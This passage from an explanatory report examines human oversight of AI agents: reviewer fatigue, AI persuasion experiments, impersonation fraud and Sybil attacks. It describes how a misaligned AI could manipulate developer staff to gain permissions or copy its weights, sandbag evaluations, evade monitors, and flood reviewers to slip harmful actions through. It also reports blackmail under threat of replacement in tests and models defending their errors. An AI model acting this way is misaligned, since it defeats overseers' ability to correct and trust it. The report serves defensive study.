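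For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full record and linked each item to its evidence. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer did so in 230 seconds on average, down from 271. Overall accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, which could be due to chance in such a small study. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The new display may have contributed to this, because its checklist copied the agent's own claims and showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement.

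Supervision can also narrow what a person looks at. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied people using web pages with 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as pre-ticked boxes and hidden terms. Only the pages were deceptive, not the prompts or the agent. Participants did some tasks alone and supervised an agent in others. According to the paper's text, supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks. In its results table, however, people supervising an agent avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone in ten tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. The percentages suggest that each figure is based on only about a dozen people.

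Supervision sometimes helped a lot, as with pre-selected settings, where avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. But participants often avoided a trick without recognising it, because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. They reported noticing fewer manipulative designs when supervising than when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." An approver who sees only the option an agent has chosen may have the same difficulty.

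### When more review catches less

Sending a reviewer more actions is safer only if the reviewer stays attentive. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) presents a mathematical model of what happens when attention lapses, based on a simulation with assumed values rather than a study of human reviewers.

In the model, a program called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer. The probability that the reviewer catches a harmful action is:

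r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

The terms are:

- ℓ, the load, is the number of requests the reviewer has received so far;
- C, the capacity, is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before reliability starts to fall;
- s, the slope, is the reliability lost with each request after that;
- r_min, the floor, is the lowest reliability the reviewer can reach.

Turan sets s, the drop in the catch rate for each request beyond the reviewer's capacity, at 0.02 and r_min, the lowest catch rate, at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every harmful action among the first 25 requests. The chance of catching one then falls to 50% at request 50 and reaches the 20% floor at request 65.

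Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions in a day, ten of them harmful. A selective guard sends the reviewer 40 actions, including eight of the harmful ones, and lets the other two run. If the harmful actions are spread evenly through the queue, the reviewer's average reliability over the 40 requests is 0.94, so the reviewer catches about 7.5 of the eight. If the guard sends all 200 actions, the reviewer sees all ten harmful ones, but average reliability falls to 0.38 and the reviewer catches only about 3.8 of them.

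Turan ran the model on 125 sample actions, 83 of which needed approval or blocking. With a capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer was sent 64% of all actions. An attacker could exploit the same decline by hiding one malicious action behind harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions and a guard that sent most of them for review, the attack succeeded 40% of the time.

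The conclusion depends heavily on the floor. If the reviewer in the 200-action example never fell below 80% reliability, sending them everything would catch about 8.3 harmful actions, and using the selective guard would catch about 7.6. Turan acknowledges that nobody has yet measured the floor for people reviewing agents. The formula also has no term for rest, and it assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, but Yan's participants were fairly fresh and still approved 40.3% of the overreaching requests. The model is useful mainly for showing what a company would need to measure before deciding how many requests to send to one person.

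### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override or reverse the output and stop the system. Finally, they must be able to remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the system, which the article calls automation bias.

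The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. The stand-alone category covers listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. An agent that pays a manufacturer's suppliers would probably fall outside that category.

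Mitchell and colleagues argue that somebody has to judge what an agent does while it is running, because developers build agents to handle situations that nobody specified in advance and tests before release cannot cover every sequence of actions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues add that users often change their minds partway through a task about what counts as a good result. Even a very capable agent would then need to consult them.

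The main objection is that a legal duty can require abilities that people don't have. Mitchell and colleagues point out that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but say little about whether they can realistically do it at each decision. A company could formally meet such a duty by adding an approval prompt, then blame the employee who clicked "approve". Awareness of automation bias may not be enough. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results from the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, which may partly reflect practice. Their confidence, however, was no better matched to their performance.

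These findings are a stronger argument against a law that merely requires a human approver than against Article 14, which requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. It is hard to argue that a system meets this requirement if its provider sends overseers hundreds of unreadable prompts. But the article sets no minimum detection rate or limit on requests per person, so regulators and courts will have to decide what "effectively" means.

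### Reducing the reviewer's workload

A common proposal is to sort actions into risk tiers. Harmless or easily reversible actions run automatically, uncertain ones go to a person, and the software blocks the most dangerous ones. This requires a guard that can tell the tiers apart. On Turan's deliberately difficult examples, the guard avoided missing dangerous actions only by also sending nearly every safe one for review. The correct tier can also be a matter of opinion. When Turan had an AI model judge the 125 actions in three different roles, the "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 safe, while the "cautious" one called 45 safe.

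Showing people fewer prompts does not necessarily improve their decisions. The AI model in Yan's study removed eight of the 18 prompts and still showed users every overreaching action, which is close to ideal filtering. People approved 46.1% of those actions, slightly more than the group that saw all 18 prompts did. Filtering might help more over a full working day, as fatigue builds up, but it cannot correct for an approver who is willing to say yes from the start.

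Firm rules avoid that problem by settling some decisions without a prompt. In Yan's study, "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions, but also 11 actions that the task required. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient and asking about new ones. The system could propose these after repeated approvals, but a rule learned from careless approvals would make the carelessness permanent. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

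Better displays of evidence can help reviewers find mistakes, but they can also give reviewers more to read, so a company that adds evidence without reducing the number of requests may exhaust its reviewers sooner. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* compared four displays, but each participant made only 12 decisions, so it cannot show how well people use any of the displays through a long shift.

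Dissanayake and colleagues propose displays that show what the checks have established and which requirements nobody has tested. For the Northfield payment, a note that no record confirms delivery would be more useful than a green tick beside the account number, because it would direct the manager's limited attention to the fact the decision depends on.

Employers can also rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and make sure they keep practising the skills they need to judge the agent's work, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. They base these measures on research into other kinds of automation and do not test them on people supervising agents. Turan's formula gives a rough estimate of how much sharing the work might help. If five people each reviewed 40 of the 200 actions in the earlier example, they would catch about 9.4 of the ten harmful ones, compared with 3.8 for one person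 reviewing them all.

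## How far an AI can persuade the person who decides

The approvers in those experiments made mistakes without anyone trying to influence them, but an agent can argue for the action it proposes. Researchers have measured how well AI systems change people's minds in conversation, but mostly with members of the public discussing politics or small donations. A finance manager differs from those people in ways that could make persuasion harder or easier.

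### AI against champion debaters and professional fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments. The team, based mainly at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

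The human persuaders in the first experiment were 132 randomly chosen online workers, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, had three weeks' notice and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. The third experiment used 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

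| Human persuaders | Change in agreement produced by the humans | Further change produced by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The row for coached debaters compares them only with the AI conversations in their own experiment. Measured the same way, the AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 points. Coaching led the debaters to make 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. In the first two experiments, no individual human had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34%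 after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. They first talked with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. Compared with the control group, participants gave 21.3 percentage points more of the bonus after talking to the AI and 6.6 points more after talking to a canvasser. Linch (2026) objects that we may learn little about real donation decisions from gifts of less than a pound, in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought.

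The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. But this fading does little to protect an approver, because they may release an irreversible payment at the end of the conversation.

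### Slowing the AI to human speed

The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. To test whether speed and length explained the AI's advantage, Hackenburg and colleagues added a restricted AI to the second experiment. It waited 92 seconds on average before replying and wrote about as much as a debater. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval from 1.7 points lower to 1.6 points higher).

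The restricted AI also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Participants rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood fell by only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

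This suggests that the AI wins by supplying more information rather than by a rhetorical trick, but the cause is not fully settled. The experiment changed speed and length together, so it cannot separate their effects, and it did not vary the number of claims by itself. More claims could persuade better because each adds a little, because one of them is likely to suit the listener, or because people take a long list of reasons as a sign of a strong case.

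Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). If an agent gave the finance manager 37 claims in favour of paying Northfield, checking them at two minutes each would take more than an hour. Shorter messages would take less time to check, but they would not make the agent harmless, since the restricted AI still moved opinions by nearly ten points, about as much as a coached champion debater.

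### Eight weeks of hints and one open conversation

All of these participants had agreed to a conversation with someone who was trying to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the persuasion is hidden in everyday use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these users into three groups:

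- One group's chatbot argued against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- A second group used an ordinary chatbot.
- The third used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The researchers then counted how many people supported a basic income of $1,500 a month. The hidden arguments moved support by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which is indistinguishable from no effect (95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7). The open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a more sensitive three-question scale, the hidden arguments had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

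One reason was a lack of opportunities. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of its conversations with the first group, and 40% of that group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics partway through to create more openings. Rarity explains only part of the result, because even among people whom the hidden arguments reached, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. The passages naming basic income typically totalled 54 words in a hidden attempt and 212 in an open one, so the hidden attempts also contained much less argument.

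Users in the first group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to keep using it. The difference in perceived persuasive intent was only 0.13 standard deviations, so one manager with one agent probably could not detect it, although a researcher comparing thousands of users can.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies. Their argument depends on people rarely discussing politics with a chatbot, but an agent that needs approval for a payment has to bring the payment up. It can then give as many reasons as the prompt allows. In this respect the finance manager is closer to the participants in the open conversation, although the manager would know that the agent was asking for something.

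### From opinions to actions

An approver's private opinion matters less than whether they approve the action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used AI to persuade people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Their two experiments involved 14,779 British adults and eight petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations averaged seven minutes. Compared with a neutral conversation, they increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

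The study also found that success at changing opinions did not predict success at changing behaviour. Across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, the effects on support for a petition and on signing it were almost uncorrelated (0.05). The second experiment tested eight persuasion strategies, including asking people to plan when they would act and moving them from small commitments to larger ones. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the AI combine all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

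These results make it risky to infer too much from the test of speed and length, which measured opinions and has not been run with approvals. If information isn't the main thing that moves people to act, limiting how much an agent writes may protect approvers' beliefs more than their decisions.

The petition study's effects on behaviour were also concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The conversation led them to act on that support. Many approvers are in a similar position because they expect most requests to be legitimate. A manager who is inclined to pay Northfield but has put it off may need much less persuading than one who suspects fraud.

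AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) draws on two years of the institute's research, with dozens of studies and more than 80,000 participants, to examine what AI can get people to do. Faisal's *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (2026) reports that petition signing rose from about 21% to about 40%. Much of AISI's research has concerned public issues, including a set of experiments that tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 participants. This is strong evidence that a short conversation can change beliefs and actions that take little effort, but weaker evidence about decisions with serious consequences that people make as part of their jobs.

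### From survey participants to approvers

A finance manager has several advantages over the participants in these studies, including greater knowledge. In the comparison with human experts, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among people who knew more. That difference is modest, and it concerns the AI's lead over humans rather than its total effect. Professional expertise may help more, because it includes knowing which facts to check.

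The manager's question also has a factual answer, unlike the question of whether a country should adopt a particular policy. Warehouse staff can check whether they received Northfield's parts. The manager has more at stake than the participants, who risked £1 or a signature. A manager who pays a fraudster may have to explain the loss to an employer.

Involving colleagues and allowing extra time should also help, though time alone may do little. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues had participants discuss social media with a chatbot that was either favourable towards it or balanced. Three weeks later, about 60% of the favourable chatbot's effect remained. A manager who waits until tomorrow to approve the Northfield payment will probably still believe the story about urgent parts. Waiting helps mainly if the manager uses the time to phone the warehouse, or if a colleague objects.

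An agent may also find persuasion easier because it deals with the same manager every day and can learn which arguments have worked. Evidence that repeated contact strengthens persuasion is still thin. The weekly surveys in the eight-week experiment showed no growing effect, and the larger effect among people who trusted the chatbot could have been due to chance. But those people heard the hidden arguments only two or three times on average. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes longer AISI studies in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. This suggests that attachment can outlast enjoyment, but it does not show that attached users approve worse decisions.

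The manager's dependence on the agent for information is probably more important. The survey participants had their own knowledge of politics, but a manager may know about Northfield only because the agent summarised its emails, searched for its website and reported the delivery. Asking the agent whether the parts have arrived would then feel like a check, but the answer would come from the same source as the request. None of the persuasion experiments described so far reproduced this dependence.

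### When professionals challenge the answer

The closest evidence from professional work comes from a study of Boston Consulting Group consultants who used GPT-4 on a business problem. When consultants checked the model's facts, pointed out flaws or disagreed, it often argued harder for its original answer, which the researchers call "persuasion bombing". Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that the study involved 244 consultants, while Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, report 72.

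The model appealed to its own credibility, to logic and to emotion. As MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* explains, it also sent large amounts of unrequested data and analysis. This resembles the flow of claims in the AISI experiments, but here it started because the consultant tried to check the model's output. If the finance manager asked an agent to justify the Northfield payment, the agent might give ten more reasons to pay but no new evidence of delivery.

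The study shows a model defending its answers, but it does not show that reviewers usually give in, and it used a 2023 model. Hila Lifshitz, one of the study's researchers, therefore goes too far in concluding, in an MIT Sloan article, that "The entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised." Downes adds that the business problem may have had no correct answer, in which case defending the first analysis would not necessarily be an error. The more cautious lesson is that a reviewer should not rely on questioning the model that produced the answer. The MIT Sloan article recommends separate automated evaluators that run alongside the system.

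An experiment whose questions have definite answers gives clearer evidence of harm. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* cites a quiz in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer people towards right or wrong answers. It did better than human persuaders in both directions, even though the researchers paid both the quiz-takers and the human persuaders for good performance. People with a reason to be correct were still open to bad advice. However, a quiz-taker can't check a claim by phoning a warehouse, as someone approving a payment could, and no experiment described here tested trained approvers on large real payments.

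### The dispute over superhuman persuasion

A more capable AI might persuade people better than any human can. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) defines superhuman persuasion as being meaningfully better than the best humans, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face politics, on several important dimensions. The definition includes lying, choosing which true facts to mention, building relationships and changing what people believe others will do. It doesn't require anything like hypnosis.

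Linch's case has five steps:

1. AI persuasion is already within the human range.
2. It could soon go well beyond the best humans.
3. That ability would be important in many of the most likely ways for AI to take control from people.
4. Even without a takeover, it could spread false beliefs or fix people's preferences before they had reflected on them properly.
5. Society should therefore do much more to reduce and counteract it.

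The second step is the least certain. In the AISI experiments, AI beat skilled humans at persuasion in short text conversations, but most of its lead appears to come from the volume of information it gave. That advantage may stop growing once readers cannot absorb any more. Linch thinks AI persuades better than professionals but not as well as the best humans in laboratory tests, and that outside them it is only between the average person and the average professional. After a November 2026 report on the speed of AI research, Linch came to think it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion would arrive before fully automated AI research.

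Laboratory tests could also underestimate how persuasive AI is. In the October article, Linch compares two evaluations of GPT-4o on the kind of arguments people post in a Reddit debating forum. Paid raters placed its arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. In an undisclosed experiment on the forum itself, AI accounts reached the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. Those accounts lied about who they were, including by posing as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The gap may therefore reflect any weakness in the laboratory test as well as the benefit of lying, which a dishonest agent would also have.

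Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies already had a superhuman persuader, we should see it working, and finds no evidence that it is. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, thinks it may be hard to turn persuasive ability into real influence. The lack of visible effects is good evidence against claims that AI can already sway whole populations. It is less reassuring about an agent that needs someone's approval, because the agent doesn't have to compete for that person's attention.

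### Trust earned by useful work

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes an AI that earns trust through good advice rather than persuading like a salesman. In its example, an AI gives a politician excellent advice for months. The politician once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. When the AI later claims that a longtime adviser is disloyal, the politician has good reason to believe it. Staff reports and messages from voters appear to support the claim, but many of them also come from AI. When the politician asks for evidence against the claim, the AI supplies weak counterarguments.

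The essay argues that persuasion depends more on incentives than on eloquence. People who distrust a highly competent AI work more slowly and may lose out to those who trust it. The AI also controls which facts they see, so it may not need to tell many direct lies. The essay doesn't claim that an AI could convince people of every falsehood, such as that one plus one equals three. It deliberately assumes a bad case, in which AI systems want to deceive, cooperate with one another and face few safeguards.

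One reply is that people in power have always depended on advisers who know more than they do. Lawyers, civil servants and accountants control information and have interests of their own, and some have deceived the people they served. Their clients and superiors have still been able to resist them, because they can consult rivals, order audits and punish dishonesty. A good record is only limited evidence of honesty, since an adviser who tells the truth about a hundred routine matters may be waiting to lie about an important one. Sensible organisations therefore require separate checks on large decisions.

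The reply is convincing as long as those checks remain independent, but weaker if the same AI drafts the adviser's report, the rival's response and the auditor's summary. Two different AI systems might expose each other's errors, but the essay notes that someone would have to arrange this, and that people might not know which system to believe.

### A safety case for manipulation of a developer's staff

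Employees of AI companies are especially important approvers because they can change an AI's permissions, weaken its monitoring or give it access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the model). *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* examines how an AI with goals contrary to its developer's might influence them. The AI could offer rewards, make threats, use good or bad arguments, or create false beliefs by lying or leaving out information. It might also gradually earn a safety team's trust, then present each new permission as necessary for research.

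The paper argues that such an AI would probably try this, that it would probably succeed without specific defences, and that the result could be catastrophic. As evidence that an AI would try, it cites tests in which Claude Opus 4 attempted to blackmail an engineer in 84% of simulated scenarios where it faced replacement. Because the scenarios were fictional, the tests show that a model can choose blackmail but not how often it would do so in real use.

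The proposed response is a safety case, meaning a structured, evidence-backed argument that using a system in a particular setting carries an acceptable risk. In the paper's example, the developer claims that the chance of a model copying its own weights out of the company is at most one in a million per year. The developer must support this claim separately for hacking and for manipulation, and can do so for manipulation in three ways.

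An inability argument holds that the model could not manipulate staff even if it tried. The evidence can be direct, from realistic tests with human participants, or indirect, from showing that the model lacks something it would need, such as knowledge of its situation, the ability to plan over many steps or an understanding of what other people think. According to the paper, direct tests are preferable because a list of necessary abilities might be incomplete.

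Its example standard for direct tests is 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Even if the model never succeeded, testers would need about 4,600 attempts per task to establish this, each with a human participant. The standard would still fall far short of the one-in-a-million claim if attempts were frequent. A model that tried once a day with a 0.1% chance of success each time would have about a 31% chance of succeeding at least once in a year.

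A model might also hide its ability during tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The paper suggests testing in varied settings and adding random noise to the model's weights. Noise should make a weak model steadily worse, but it may at first improve the performance of a model that is hiding its ability. None of these methods gives complete assurance. The paper concluded in 2025 that developers could still rely on inability arguments. That conclusion is harder to defend now that AI has outperformed champion debaters and, according to AISI, a model has used social engineering on a real software maintainer during a test.

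A control argument is that safeguards would stop the model from manipulating people even if it were able and willing to. The developer can monitor conversations for signs of manipulation, restrict how the AI presents information to staff, and make employees and technical systems more resistant to it. Monitoring is difficult because a misleading recommendation can look like ordinary help, and a slow campaign may contain no single message that stands out. But Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors could compare its answers to the same questions over time. This might reveal a consistent slant that no individual employee would notice.

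In a trustworthiness argument, developers claim that the model would not attempt manipulation even if it could succeed. They can look for evidence in honeypots, which are staged situations where the model appears to have a chance to misbehave unseen, or in training records that show it learning to reject deception. According to the paper, current methods are largely insufficient, because a model may recognise a honeypot and training records cannot prove how it will behave once it is in use.

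## Coordinated impersonation and false corroboration

An approver who distrusts a persuasive request can ask other people about it. This is usually sensible, because several people who know different things are unlikely to make the same mistake. The check fails if all the answers come from whoever made the request.

### What five endorsements are worth

Suppose the finance manager thinks there is a one in five chance that Northfield is an honest supplier, or odds of 1 to 4. The manager writes to five companies that Northfield lists as customers. Each would praise an honest supplier 80% of the time and a dishonest one 40% of the time, so each good reference doubles the odds that Northfield is honest. If the five companies reply independently and all praise Northfield, the odds rise by a factor of 2⁵ = 32, to 8 to 1, which is a probability of 89%.

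If Northfield wrote all five replies, the probability should stay at 20%, because Northfield would have sent the same praise whether or not it was honest.

The manager usually doesn't know which of these has happened, and even a small risk of fabrication removes most of the references' value. Suppose one in ten dishonest suppliers fakes all its references and honest suppliers never do. An honest supplier then gets five good references about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and a dishonest one about 11% of the time (0.9 × 0.4⁵ + 0.1). Five good references therefore multiply the odds by 3 instead of 32, and the probability rises only to 43%. Asking more of Northfield's customers would not solve this, because no number of good references can multiply the odds by more than ten if one in ten dishonest suppliers fakes them all.

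### The Sybil problem

Computer scientists faced the same problem in peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers share work without a central operator. A network might store a file on several machines so that no single dishonest machine can destroy it. This protection fails if one attacker controls all of them. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) gave the forging of multiple identities its name and showed how hard it is to prevent.

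Douceur distinguishes an entity, which is the actual participant, from an identity, which is the name under which others see it. Participants who lack a trusted authority must either test new identities themselves or rely on members they have already accepted. Four short proofs show the limits of these methods:

- Participants can demand proof of resources, such as the solution to a hard computing puzzle. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest acceptable participant can still present ρ identities.
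- If the tests take place at different times, one attacker can pass them one after another and collect any number of identities.
- If a newcomer needs q members to vouch for it, q dishonest members can vouch for any number of false identities.
- If members don't coordinate when they admit newcomers, one attacker with minimal resources can obtain about n/q identities, where n is the number of honest members. With 1,000 honest members and a rule of five vouchers, that is 200.

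Douceur concludes that without a central authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. The proof about vouching applies most directly to the manager's reference check, because if Northfield controls the customers on its list, it can produce as many recommendations as the manager asks for.

The proofs assume unfamiliar computers that exchange only messages, whereas a manager can visit a supplier or ask a longtime colleague. A central authority is not a complete answer either, because, as *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out, it must give each entity exactly one identity, and Douceur offers no method of ensuring this. A company register, for example, can confirm that five companies exist without showing that five different people control them.

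### Posing as a trusted person

An attacker may need to impersonate only one or two people if the approver already trusts them. In February 2026, fraudsters posing as the chief executive of the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo sent a WhatsApp message to the chairman of Fideuram, a private bank the group owns. They asked for urgent transfers from Fideuram's treasury to save a financial deal abroad, according to Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026). Il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) reports that they also used AI to clone the voice of a well-known business lawyer. About €95 million left the bank, and €36 million was still missing in September.

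The same fraudsters were behind both the message and the lawyer's voice that seemed to confirm it. The chairman believed the request and told his finance department to arrange the transfers, according to Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026). Staff who checked where their instructions came from would have found that the chairman really had given the order. These details come from press reports, partly based on unnamed sources, rather than from a court.

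US prosecutors describe a similar pairing of executive and lawyer in charges against three people (US Department of Justice, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence*, 2026). They allege that the group took about $129 million from companies around the world. *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an email from the indictment, sent to an employee of a New York investment bank in October 2024. It appeared to come from the chief executive and included a nondisclosure agreement and the name of an outside lawyer to call. The agreement gave the employee a reason not to consult colleagues, and the sender had chosen the lawyer who would answer the employee's questions. Heaton (2026), in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, notes that no court has convicted any of the three on these charges and that lawyers for one of them deny the allegations.

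A video call can also mislead. In a separate case, the US Department of Justice alleges that senior staff at a telecommunications company kept collecting the salary of an employee who had left. When the personnel department asked for a video call with the employee, the senior staff allegedly arranged for an impostor to join using an AI-generated version of the employee's face.

The FBI first counted AI-related fraud separately in its report on internet crime in 2025. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the FBI received 22,364 such complaints, with losses of nearly $893 million. That is about 4% of all recorded losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI acknowledges the true figure could be higher. Victims may not know that a voice or message was artificial.

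Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses, which leaves about $261 million for everything else. Business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as executives or suppliers to obtain payments, cost $3 billion in the same year, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Even if all $261 million came from business email compromise, more than 90% of its losses would have no reported connection with AI, so most of this fraud apparently still succeeds with ordinary emails.

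### Inventing a crowd

Attackers can also invent many ordinary people, as an AI agent did in July 2026 to put pressure on a software maintainer. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in the journal *Science*, consider this on a much larger scale. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

- keep persistent identities and memories;
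- coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content;
- adapt in real time to the responses they get;
- work with little human oversight;
- can operate across several platforms.

Such a swarm could introduce the same claim into separate communities, with wording suited to each, and have its accounts like one another's posts. This would look to readers like broad agreement among people with little in common. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people follow the apparent views of their peers more than they follow evidence, so many would change their minds. Some would then repeat the claim, so real people would be spreading it alongside the fake accounts.

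They also explain why this would damage collective judgement. A crowd can outperform experts when its members judge independently, because their errors tend to cancel out. A thousand accounts repeating one operator's claim also repeat any error in it, and adding more accounts does not correct it.

Schroeder and colleagues support parts of this argument with laboratory studies in which language models changed people's deeply held beliefs, and with research showing that propagandists can use AI to publish more without losing credibility. Deepfakes appeared in 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people read, apparently so that language models will be trained on them.

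However, the article documents no campaign with all five features of a swarm. It only forecasts that one operator could run thousands of personas, test millions of message variants and slowly change a community's culture. Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms to democracy as conditional, and more likely where platforms reward engagement over authenticity. They add that people may move to smaller communities or rely more on verified news outlets, which would reduce some of the harm.

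A handful of consistent personas could be enough to attack an approver, without a full swarm. The finance manager might consult three customers, a review site and a trade forum, and those personas could supply everything the manager finds.

### Who was speaking on Moltbook

When agents communicate with each other, an attacker can pose as another agent or as the owner who gives an agent its instructions. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, showed how hard it can be to tell who is speaking.

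The site advertised 1.5 million agents, but the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the site's database, an average of 88 agents each. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program. A person could also post as an "agent", because the site had no way to check whether an AI had written a post. If 88 agents endorsed a supplier, they might all be expressing one owner's opinion.

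The database also exposed every agent's credentials, so an intruder could post and send messages under any agent's name. After Moltbook's first repairs, Wiz could still change existing posts, but Moltbook fixed the faults within hours of hearing about them. Similar impersonation could deceive an agent that takes orders from messages in its owner's name.

Some posts attracted worldwide attention because agents appeared to discuss their own consciousness, start a religion and declare hostility to humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to establish how much of this came from people. Many of the agents ran on software that woke them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. Li therefore measured how irregularly each account posted, dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their average length. A result below 0.5 suggested that an agent was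 following its schedule, and one above 1.0 that a person was prompting it.

Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments on the site, often posting within a second of one another.

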